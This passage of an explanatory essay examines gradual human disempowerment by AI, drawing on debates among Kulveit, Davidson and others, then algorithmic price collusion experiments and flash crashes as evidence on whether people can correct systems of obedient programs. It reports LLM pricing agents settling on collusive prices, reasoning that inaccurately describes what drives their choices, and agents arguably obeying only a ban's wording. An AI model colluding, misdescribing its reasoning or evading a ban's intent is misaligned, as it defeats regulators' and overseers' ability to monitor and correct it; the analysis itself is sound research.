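Each system can normally help correct the others. Workers who lose their wages can vote for redistribution, and customers can boycott a company that the law has failed to restrain. But Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of control in one system to spread to the others. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public debate. A public that admires government by AI is less likely to vote to take decisions back from it. A state that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to protect people who have lost their wages.

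*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of control as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI need not lead to either loss, since people have always delegated decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

### Everyone, or everyone but the owners?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who researches the risk that AI will concentrate power, agreed that most people could gradually lose power but doubted that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines. These owners can have AIs invest for them without supervising every decision, so competition gives them no reason to hand over ownership. As long as people have the money, they also decide which culture sells. Davidson found it hard to see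 how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AIs to warn them. Davidson guessed that all humans losing power even though alignment had been solved was about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit answered that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them. Consumer demand is a weak defence, because culture shapes what people want.

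A reader pointed out that English and French kings lost their powers through revolts and beheadings rather than gradually. If humans lost control to AI in the same way, it would look more like a violent takeover, the scenario to which gradual disempowerment is supposed to be an alternative. But the example still shows that rulers can keep their formal powers after losing their real ones.

Kulveit's more important point was that the danger depends on whom a government's AIs serve. If they serve the institution, officials may end up approving decisions that they no longer shape. If they serve the president personally, the country has moved towards a dictatorship, which citizens and officials would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee their loss of influence and change the AIs' goals. One might also expect an AI that served the state to pursue the state's official purposes,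 including protecting its people.

The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar objection, that people would ask their AIs which arrangements would take away their power, and avoid those. Kulveit imagined an AI that confirms the danger and says the government needs radical reform, but refuses to help because destabilising the government is illegal. The AI obeys the law and the person gets a correct warning, but the government doesn't change. Greenblatt's objection is still a good one for people who have the authority to change the arrangements themselves.

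One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might see the danger and accept it. A leader might gladly take a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI inherit everything afterwards. Leaders who refused such bargains could lose to those who accepted them. Even when all sides would gain from restraint, they might not agree on how to divide the gain.

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the threat and found it more convincing than expected. The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. The AIs do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and firms that use them do better than firms that don't. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that AIs deserve a share of the economy. Most people prefer AIs that play down the danger. The minority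 who want the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share shrinks. But the scenario requires alignment to stay imperfect, and Davidson doubted that it would while millions of capable AIs worked on improving it.

Opinions differ widely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to hand more and more power to AI even if each system is aligned with its user and developer, and he doubts that humanity would survive this for long. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, calls the problem potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but reports disagreement about how serious it is.

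Whether oversight fails depends largely on who is trying to exercise it. If a few hundred owners can stop their own machines but an elected government can't, Davidson is right that some humans remain in control, even though the government can no longer correct the system. Davidson's objection therefore counts heavily against the prediction that everyone will lose power, but much less against system-level resistance, which requires only that a legitimate authority be unable to correct the system. If the owners obstruct the government, this is the weak form of system-level resistance.

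### Harms that build up, and people who fight back

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a related danger she calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms, rather than a single decisive catastrophe, weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. Her scenario combines manipulation, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Each makes society worse at coping with the others. For example, a country whose people no longer trust its officials will handle a cyberattack badly, and the damage will reduce trust further.

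*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk under gradual loss of control, even though gradual disempowerment could leave people rich and comfortable while accumulative risk ends in collapse. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents. In its model, AI displaces human labour until people cannot afford basic necessities. People want the useful AI that starts this process, so most of the work of managing the risk comes later, in how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs.

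In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out feedback that would slow these processes down. Jedlička argues that in their scenarios each harm makes the next one worse and the public mostly watches. But past resistance to new technology suggests that the public would do more than watch. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The people AI now displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

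Jedlička adds that countries will not all adopt AI at the same speed or under the same rules, so a single global slide into loss of control is unlikely. People may also react before the technology arrives. If enough of them believe that AI is about to transform society, their response could redirect its development. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

The criticism is right that a forecast should include resistance, but weak resistance would only delay the loss of influence. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and automation removes 5 points a year. With no resistance, their influence runs out after 20 years. Now suppose that each year protest and new laws win back a tenth of everything lost so far. The losses then level off at 50 points, where people win back 5 points a year, as many as automation removes. If they win back only a twenty-fifth, their influence still runs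 out after about 40 years. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, but does not estimate how strong a modern equivalent would be.

Conflict can also protect the system. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to form among workers, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI. In Critch's version 1c, governments cannot shut the companies down, partly because people depend on them. Differences between countries may leave some places with working alternatives to AI, but they also give companies somewhere to move when one country tightens its rules.

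Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, as Jedlička notes, but assume that security forces strengthened by AI would contain it. Until now, a government that ordered soldiers to suppress a protest has had to worry that some would refuse. If AI-strengthened forces obey a government that no longer needs its citizens, AI that complies more reliably would make that government harder to correct.

### How soon, and at what price?

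Much of the dispute is about how far a firm or country falls behind if it keeps people in charge. In the earlier example of selection, careful firms grew ten percentage points a year more slowly than automated ones, and their market share fell from half to about 14% in twenty years. If they grew only one point more slowly, at 14% a year instead of 15%, they would still have about 46% after twenty years and would take more than two centuries to fall to 14%. Critch's story requires a gap closer to ten points, while Christiano expects it to be closer to one point, or smaller.

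Christiano and Critch are partly estimating different things. Christiano's savings example is about how much an owner loses by letting people enjoy some of what the machines produce, while Critch's board meetings example is about how much an owner loses by waiting for people to decide. An owner could avoid this delay entirely by letting an aligned AI run everything, and still grow rich. Davidson thinks this would often be wise, since a well-aligned AI might decide better than people do. But an owner who no longer follows the decisions may not know when to intervene.

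How much board reviews slow a company depends on how often its AI has to wait for them. Suppose an AI executive takes one minute over each decision, makes decisions one after another, and waits a day whenever the board reviews one. If the board reviews one decision in a hundred, the company takes about fifteen times as long as a rival with no reviews. If it reviews one in ten thousand, the company takes about 14% longer. Keeping a right to stop the AI, without routine reviews, might barely slow the company. Rare reviews are therefore practical if someone can tell which decisions need them, but a board that sees one decision in ten thousand may rely on the AI to choose.

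Nobody in this exchange measured the gap in a real market, and it will probably change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with fully autonomous AIs. At first, the penalty would therefore fall on firms that review more of their AI's work than their rivals do. But if human judgment still improves the results at that stage, reviewing more could be an advantage.

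The other disagreement is about whether people would coordinate in time. Davidson argues that people would have years to understand a gradual problem, with much better AI to help them, so it can wait while researchers work on sudden takeovers. Another of Kulveit's co-authors thought the outcome would depend on how hard it was to coordinate, and worried that people might see the problem coming and still let it happen.

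Waiting brings better information but can also make stopping more expensive. The hospital group that let an AI order its blood might get a far more accurate warning in the fifth year than in the first, but too late to stop quickly and affordably.

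## What does algorithmic price collusion show?

The dispute over Critch's companies is mostly about imagined markets, but economists have run experiments on pricing software and found that programs told only to earn as much as possible can settle on high prices and stay there. This is called tacit collusion, meaning that sellers hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. In some experiments, the economists forced one program to cut its price and recorded what happened next.

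### How high prices last without a deal

Suppose two sellers set prices every week. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 that week, but from then on both charge a low price and each earns 6 a week.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller values next week's profit compared with this week's. Call this weight d, where 0 means next week's profit counts for nothing and 1 means it counts as much as this week's. Keeping the price high forever is worth 10/(1 − d), and undercutting is worth 16 + 6d/(1 − d). Keeping the price high is worth at least as much as undercutting when d is 0.6 or more. At a weight of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100 and undercutting 70. At 0.5, keeping it high is worth 20 and undercutting 22.

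Neither seller has promised anything. Each keeps its price high because it expects a price war if it doesn't.

Fast software makes high prices easier to sustain. Suppose a seller gives next year's profit half the weight of this year's. If sellers set prices once a year, d is 0.5 and undercutting pays. If they set prices monthly, the weight on the next month is about 0.94 and the high price lasts. Slow detection has the opposite effect. If a rival takes two weeks to notice an undercut, the undercutter earns 16 twice, and the weekly weight must be at least 0.77 for prices to stay high.

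This arithmetic shows that high prices can last, but not that two sellers would reach them. Low prices can last too, because a seller that raises its price alone loses customers.

### Two programs learn to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether programs would learn to charge high prices by trial and error. Most later studies build on their experiment.

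The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging each price, given the two prices the sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each table holds 3,375 estimates. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks one at random to learn more, but it does this less often over time.

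After each period the program corrects one estimate. Suppose its estimate for a price was 5.00, it has just earned 0.30, and its highest estimate for any price in its new situation is 5.20. With a weight of 0.95 on the future, the new evidence is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24. If the program moves 15% of the way from the old estimate towards the new evidence, the estimate becomes 5.036. Nothing in this rule refers to cooperating with a rival.

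In this market, the competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither seller could earn more that period by changing its price alone. A monopolist would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions and measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Profits reached 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four. The gain mostly disappeared when the programs could not remember past prices, and it fell to 16% when the weight on the future was 0.35. The simple game above predicts the same pattern, since a seller that cannot respond to an undercut, or does not care about the response, has no reason to keep its price high.

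Learning took about 850,000 periods with typical settings, which is more than a year and a half for sellers that change prices every minute. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks at the same pace. It is unclear how many real sellers use such algorithms. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and that Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude.

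### A forced price cut comes undone

Once a pair of programs had settled on their prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let it choose its own prices again. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in response. Both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left the undercutting program worse off in the long run. Prices recovered in a similar way after a forced cut lasting five periods.

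This is a measured case in which an intervention on one component was undone, although neither program disobeyed anyone. One charged the price the researchers imposed, and the other kept following the rule it had learned. If a regulator had hoped the price cut would start lasting competition, the offset rate would have been about 1 within a few periods, because none of the reduction was left.

But the researchers controlled the seller's price for only one period, and a regulator could do so for longer. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) paired trained programs that were no longer learning with a scripted seller that always charged the competitive price. The trained programs' prices averaged only 12% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This suggests that a lasting order to one of the two sellers to charge the competitive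 price would have brought the other's price most of the way down to that level too.

### Threat or habit?

Calvano and colleagues interpret the recovery as the end of a punishment because, after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them. A system drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do that, but it makes sense in a price war.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same recovery in 98.2% of them. They then forced one program to raise its price. In 960 pairs, the other program cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut, and prices then recovered in the same way. A seller trying to deter undercutting has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of starting prices led back to the same prices. Even pairs with random numbers in their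 tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, so a recovery on its own is weak evidence of a threat.

They also calculated the best plan each program could have followed against its partner. A single undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best plan, which could involve several price changes in a row, earned 17.5% more on average than the program was earning. The programs never found these plans because they had stopped experimenting, which on this account is why prices stay high.

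Frick finds some cases of each. Punishments made a one-period undercut unprofitable in 36% of simulations. In the rest, the gain from undercutting was typically only hundredths of a percent. The disagreement is partly about which deviations to check, since a program's next price can be close to optimal even when a different long-term plan would earn more.

A regulator would deal with a threat and a habit differently. A habit that belongs to one pair should disappear when its members get new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs and did not let them learn, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had earlier done the same with programs that kept learning. The programs' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. So the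 effect of changing partners also wore off, but more slowly than that of the forced price cut. If relearning takes 30,000 periods, it would take three weeks for sellers that reprice every minute and 82 years for sellers that reprice once a day.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. It studies petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

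Stations do not announce that they have bought such software, so the economists had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the team, explain the method in an article with the same title. The economists looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

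Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, which should depend less on any one station's circumstances.

Adopting the software raised margins by about 15%, which would take a station from 8 cents a litre to 9.2. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition and didn't just help stations manage their costs. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. They then rose by almost 40%, which would take 8 cents to about 11. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

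The study is much closer to real life than the simulations, but the economists could not see which software each station used. They therefore can't tell whether separate programs adapted to one another or rivals bought their software from the same supplier. Nobody forced a station to cut its price either, so the study provides no evidence about whether prices would stay down after an intervention.

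### Trading programs that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found similar behaviour in a simulated financial market. A trader who knows that a share is underpriced wants to buy it, but buying a lot pushes up the price and reveals what the trader knows. Informed traders who compete will rush to buy, and the price soon reflects their information. If they all limit their buying, they can profit for longer.

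The simulated traders were reinforcement-learning programs, which learned from the profits of their past trades. They came to hold back "without agreement, communication, or intent" in two ways. In some markets, the programs traded cautiously until a price movement suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, and then they all did. In others, they gave up on aggressive trading too readily after it had gone badly by chance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found something similar to this second pattern in pricing programs, where prices stayed high because no program tried anything else.

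Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, so the word cannot apply where the researchers themselves deny there was one. This objection is to the word and doesn't affect the size of the programs' extra profits. But courts have a similar difficulty with cases without an agreement.

### Language models as sellers

Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts with no knowledge of business, a large language model has been trained on text about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the market designed by Calvano and colleagues. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises the results and repeats part of the experiment.

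Fish and colleagues told the agents to seek high long-run profits and did not mention collusion. They used two versions of the prompt. Many runs came close to monopoly profits when the prompt emphasised avoiding anything that would undermine profitability. When it instead included a reminder that a lower price could sell more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The researchers then went back to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and restarted the run. The agent charged more than it had the first time, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

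Garra used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, 29% ended above the competitive price.

Prices also depend on what the agents can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared several agent setups in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw a full record of their rival's prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high, even when customers always bought from the cheapest seller. Agents that received only summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing less often, moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, the two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history.

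Bichler and colleagues also found that a well-informed rival could exploit an agent that kept its price high. One learning program priced just below the agent and took 71% of the two sellers' combined profit. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped keeping its price high and both prices fell.

### Which differences break collusion?

Most of these experiments use identical sellers, but real competitors differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one difference between sellers at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on open-source DeepSeek models.

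| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

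The game at the start of this section explains the second row. A seller that puts a weight of 0.5 on the future will undercut even if its rival's weight is 0.9, and the patient seller then has no high price to protect. Unequal data works like slow detection, because a seller cannot respond to an undercut it cannot see.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reached a different conclusion by studying markets with four sellers, run by low-cost models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. When one model ran all four sellers, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT sellers earned less than competitive sellers would have, because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Markets that mixed models averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers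 together reached 92%. With one seller for each model, the figure was only 2%, but even this drop was not statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

The two studies' findings about mixing can both be right. Keppo and colleagues changed the sellers' goals, information or type of algorithm. Lee changed only the model, keeping the goals and information the same. Keppo and colleagues also found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. So if sellers buy software from different companies but give it the same instructions and data, the variety may protect customers less than one would hope.

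The two studies conflict more directly on the number of sellers. Four Claude sellers charged about 43% more than the competitive price in Lee's study, while four agents charged 11% more in the study by Keppo and colleagues. The studies used different models and market designs, so neither figure reliably indicates how many competitors a real market needs to keep prices competitive.

### Reading what the agents write

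Language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, and a regulator might hope to find collusion there. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this idea on nine models. From each model's written reasoning they extracted its claims about causes, such as that a rival's price affected its own. They then used statistical tests to find which factors predicted its prices, and compared the two lists. If each list had three items and two appeared in both, the overlap would be two out of four distinct items, or 0.5.

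Models whose reasoning accurately described their behaviour were not reliably less collusive. With three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning was the most accurate, yet the model kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's reasoning openly stated an aim to cooperate but was inaccurate about what drove its prices. Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning cannot be the only safeguard.

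Word counts from Lee's study show how simply searching agents' notes for mentions of collusion would mislead. DeepSeek's notes mentioned collusion in 34% of entries, the highest share of any model, although its markets were much less collusive than Claude's or Gemini's. GPT's notes mentioned it in 0.1% of entries while its prices drifted above the monopoly level. Reasoning is still useful evidence, since Fish and colleagues could change prices by changing the notes. But an agent that truthfully writes that it will match its rival and avoid a price war has described a lawful business decision.

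### Bans, damages and new sellers

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied firms that choose how much of several products to make and can collude by dividing the products among themselves. A written ban had no reliable effect over 90 runs. When separate software monitored the market and imposed penalties under published rules, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%.

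It is hard to say whether an agent that keeps its price high after such a ban has disobeyed. "Do not coordinate with competitors" is a clear order to a manager who could telephone a competitor, but an agent that cannot contact its rival and only reacts to public prices may be complying with the wording of the ban. An order to charge no more than 1.50 would not have this ambiguity.

Changing the incentives or the market worked better than a warning. When Garra deducted expected legal damages from the agents' profits, prices under the more collusive prompt came close to the competitive level. Adding a random entrant, an extra seller that competed for customers, had the strongest effect. In Calvano and colleagues' study, a seller that entered and left at random had less effect. It reduced the profit gain of their Q-learning programs from 85% to less than 60%, still far above the competitive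 level.

### No agreement to prosecute

Competition authorities can already punish firms that agree to fix prices and use software to do it. Clark and Ershov explain that a firm that independently adopts a pricing program does not break the law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result. High prices have many possible causes, and authorities cannot inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head, so they look for communication between competitors.

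Regulators can inspect a program. Clark and Ershov suggest banning rules that make collusion likely, or testing programs in simulated markets and flagging those that punish price cuts. But the random tables of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that a test that looked only for a price drop followed by a recovery could flag programs that had learned nothing, so it would need comparison cases.

The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. It is an easier case because competitors who share one program and feed it private data have a common link that a court can examine. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, alleging that landlords used the software to coordinate. The US Department of Justice sued in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage would stop using competitors' private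 data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the theory behind the case, which is that shared information makes coordination possible.

New state laws also focus on shared software. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners and recommends prices. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. Two petrol stations whose separately built pricing programs read each other's posted prices would probably fall outside both laws.

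Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, which helps drivers find cheap fuel but also lets each station's software track rivals' prices. Hiding rivals' prices lowered prices in experiments by Bichler and colleagues, but a government that hid petrol prices from rival stations would also hide them from drivers.

### How close is this to resistance?

Price collusion, like system-level resistance, may have no guilty component. It can even be unclear whom to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and helped keep prices up, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less. Fining the seller that led prices up would therefore not penalize the one that gained most.

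The forced price cut still doesn't meet the definition, which requires the authority to have used the widest order available. The researchers ordered only one of the two sellers to cut its price, and only for one period. A government could cap both prices, and obedient programs would then charge no more than the cap. The government's main difficulty would be deciding where to set it. Anyone can calculate that the competitive price in the simulation is 1.47, but in a real market that price depends on costs that firms keep private.

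Dependence is also missing from price collusion, since only the sellers lose when it ends. The hospital group in the earlier example, by contrast, could not switch off its ordering agent without postponing operations. Replacement even helps the regulator here, because new suppliers help lower the price, whereas they undo a government's efforts to stop a harmful product.

The closest parallel is changing the partners, which worked well at first but wore off as the programs relearned. If such programs repriced every minute, a regulator would have to keep intervening, perhaps every few weeks. In the RealPage case, the proposed federal settlement came three years after the first lawsuits.

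## What do flash crashes show?

A flash crash is a steep fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. As with price collusion, every program can follow its instructions while the market produces a result that none of the programs' owners wanted. Unlike collusion, which holds prices in place, a flash crash moves them so fast that an overseer may have only seconds to react. Exchanges have therefore built automatic ways to halt trading. Their track record is some of the best evidence on whether people can stop a fast system of programs that all follow their instructions.

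### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, combines records of every E-mini trade with the official account by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

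At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. Fast traders, ordinary investors and arbitrageurs bought some of the contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between linked markets, also sold the underlying shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

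The fast traders were 16 accounts out of more than 15,000, and they had done about a third of all trading on the previous three days. They bought and sold constantly but together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't absorb the selling program's 75,000. According to the regulators, they began passing contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. The selling program sold more when trading volume rose, whether or not there were new buyers. If fast traders swapped 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 900 more in the next.

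By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The fast traders then sold about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated, and the price fell further. At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, as it was designed to do when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had started.

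No program had disobeyed. The selling program did what its owner had set it to do, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders responded to price changes as they had on the previous three days. A simple pause in trading stopped the crash and did almost no harm, which counts against the idea that systems of obedient programs are hard to halt. Nobody had to find the source of the trouble first. The price recovered even though the selling program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed.

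A single pause is not enough evidence that pausing caused the recovery, because buyers might have returned anyway. The pause also covered only E-minis, which trade on a single exchange that could stop all trading in them at once. American shares trade on many exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Exchanges later cancelled trades at such extreme prices, but a hospital that had already postponed operations could not undo the delay.

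### More than a thousand halts in one morning

After 2010, US exchanges adopted rules that pause trading in a single security when its price moves outside a set band. On 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, these rules triggered so many pauses that the pauses interfered with one another.

Exchange-traded funds were central to the trouble. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Suppose a fund holds one $10 share in each of ten companies, so its basket is worth $100. If the fund's price falls to $95, a trader can buy the fund, sell the ten shares and make $5. Traders who do this keep the fund's price close to the value of its basket.

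Now suppose four of the ten shares are not trading, and each may have fallen by anything from 10% to 30%. The basket is then worth between $88 and $96. A trader who buys the fund at $95 could gain at most $1 but lose as much as $7, and can't sell the four shares to find out what they are worth. The sensible response is to offer a much lower price or stop buying. Global X, which sells such funds, reports that many traders did this on 24 August, and that some funds traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings.

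InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Those products were halted more than three times each on average, while 80% of all exchange-traded products were not halted at all. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, by the investment fund trade association ICI, puts the total at more than 1,300 and argues that the halts themselves worked but reopening was the problem. One exchange reopened trading with an auction that kept the new price within a set range of the last one, while others used different methods. Some exchanges kept waiting orders during a halt, and others returned them to brokers.

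WisdomTree, another fund seller, had a fund of Japanese shares that traded in an orderly way that morning even though the Japanese market was closed. Traders could estimate the shares' value from their closing prices, but they had more trouble with American shares whose trading kept stopping and starting. Halts can't explain everything, because the price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index also swung wildly, although all the Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

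A separate safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, should halt all US share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, but the breaker did not trip. According to the SEC's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the published index used prices only from the exchange where each share had its main listing. By 9:35, five minutes after the opening, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, and the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. If shares making up 40% of an index have not opened and the others have fallen by 8%, the index shows a fall of only 4.8%. The published S&P 500 never showed a fall of more than 5.2% that day.

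So the market had a working mechanism for halting trading, but the measurement meant to trigger it was faulty. A halt may not have helped anyway, since the tracking fund had already risen above its opening price by 9:40. The episode shows a problem with divided authority. Each halt was reasonable for the security it covered, but it removed information that traders needed to price other securities. Like the crash of 2010, this was not a case of resistance.

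### Crypto's missing brake

In October 2025 the cryptocurrency market crashed without a market-wide halt. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from about $122,600 to $104,800, after President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' positions.

Such forced closures, called liquidations, can trigger more liquidations. Suppose a trader puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 of Bitcoin. If the price falls by 8%, only $2 of the trader's own money is left, so the exchange's software sells the Bitcoin before the loss reaches the lender. The sale pushes the price down further and brings the next borrower closer to liquidation. Each sale follows rules that the customer accepted in advance.

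When forced sales and an exchange's insurance fund can't cover the losses, a backstop called auto-deleveraging closes other customers' profitable positions. This protects the exchange but can hurt careful traders. Someone who owns $100 of Bitcoin might also hold a contract that gains value when Bitcoin falls, so that the two cancel out. If the exchange closes the contract, the trader is exposed to any further fall and has a reason to sell the Bitcoin. CryptoSlate's *How $150 billion was liquidated from crypto market in 2025* describes auto-deleveraging as a safeguard that ended up amplifying the crash.

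Meanwhile, many of the firms that normally buy had pulled back. The writer Molly White recounts that the price of one token, Cosmos, briefly fell from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, a large exchange, and that there was no systemwide pause to give buyers time to return. The law firm Seward & Kissel adds that each crypto exchange chooses its own circuit breaker or has none, and that problems on one exchange can cause more forced sales on others.

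Jenna Wright, an executive at the trading company LMAX Group, argues in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age* that the damage was localised and that the market broadly passed a real-life stress test. Her company has an interest in that conclusion, but Bitcoin's fall did end without a market-wide trading halt. No one was in a position to order the whole market to stop, so the crash is better evidence about divided authority than about resistance to oversight. It is also evidence of how a rule that protects one exchange can pass losses on to everyone else.

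### Can a halt cause the panic it is meant to prevent?

Exchanges publish the levels at which their circuit breakers trip, so traders can see a halt coming. If they hurry to trade before it, the price may reach that level sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose an index starts the day at 100 and has fallen to 94, and trading stops if it reaches 93. An investor who needs cash by the afternoon thinks the price is as likely to rise as to fall, so would normally have no reason to sell. But the investor also sees a 40% chance of a halt, and being unable to sell would cost 3. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 1.2, so the investor would rather sell at any price above 92.8 than wait. If enough investors are in this position, their sales will trigger the halt. At 98, with only a 1% chance of a halt, the expected cost of waiting is 0.03, so investors have little reason to sell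 early.

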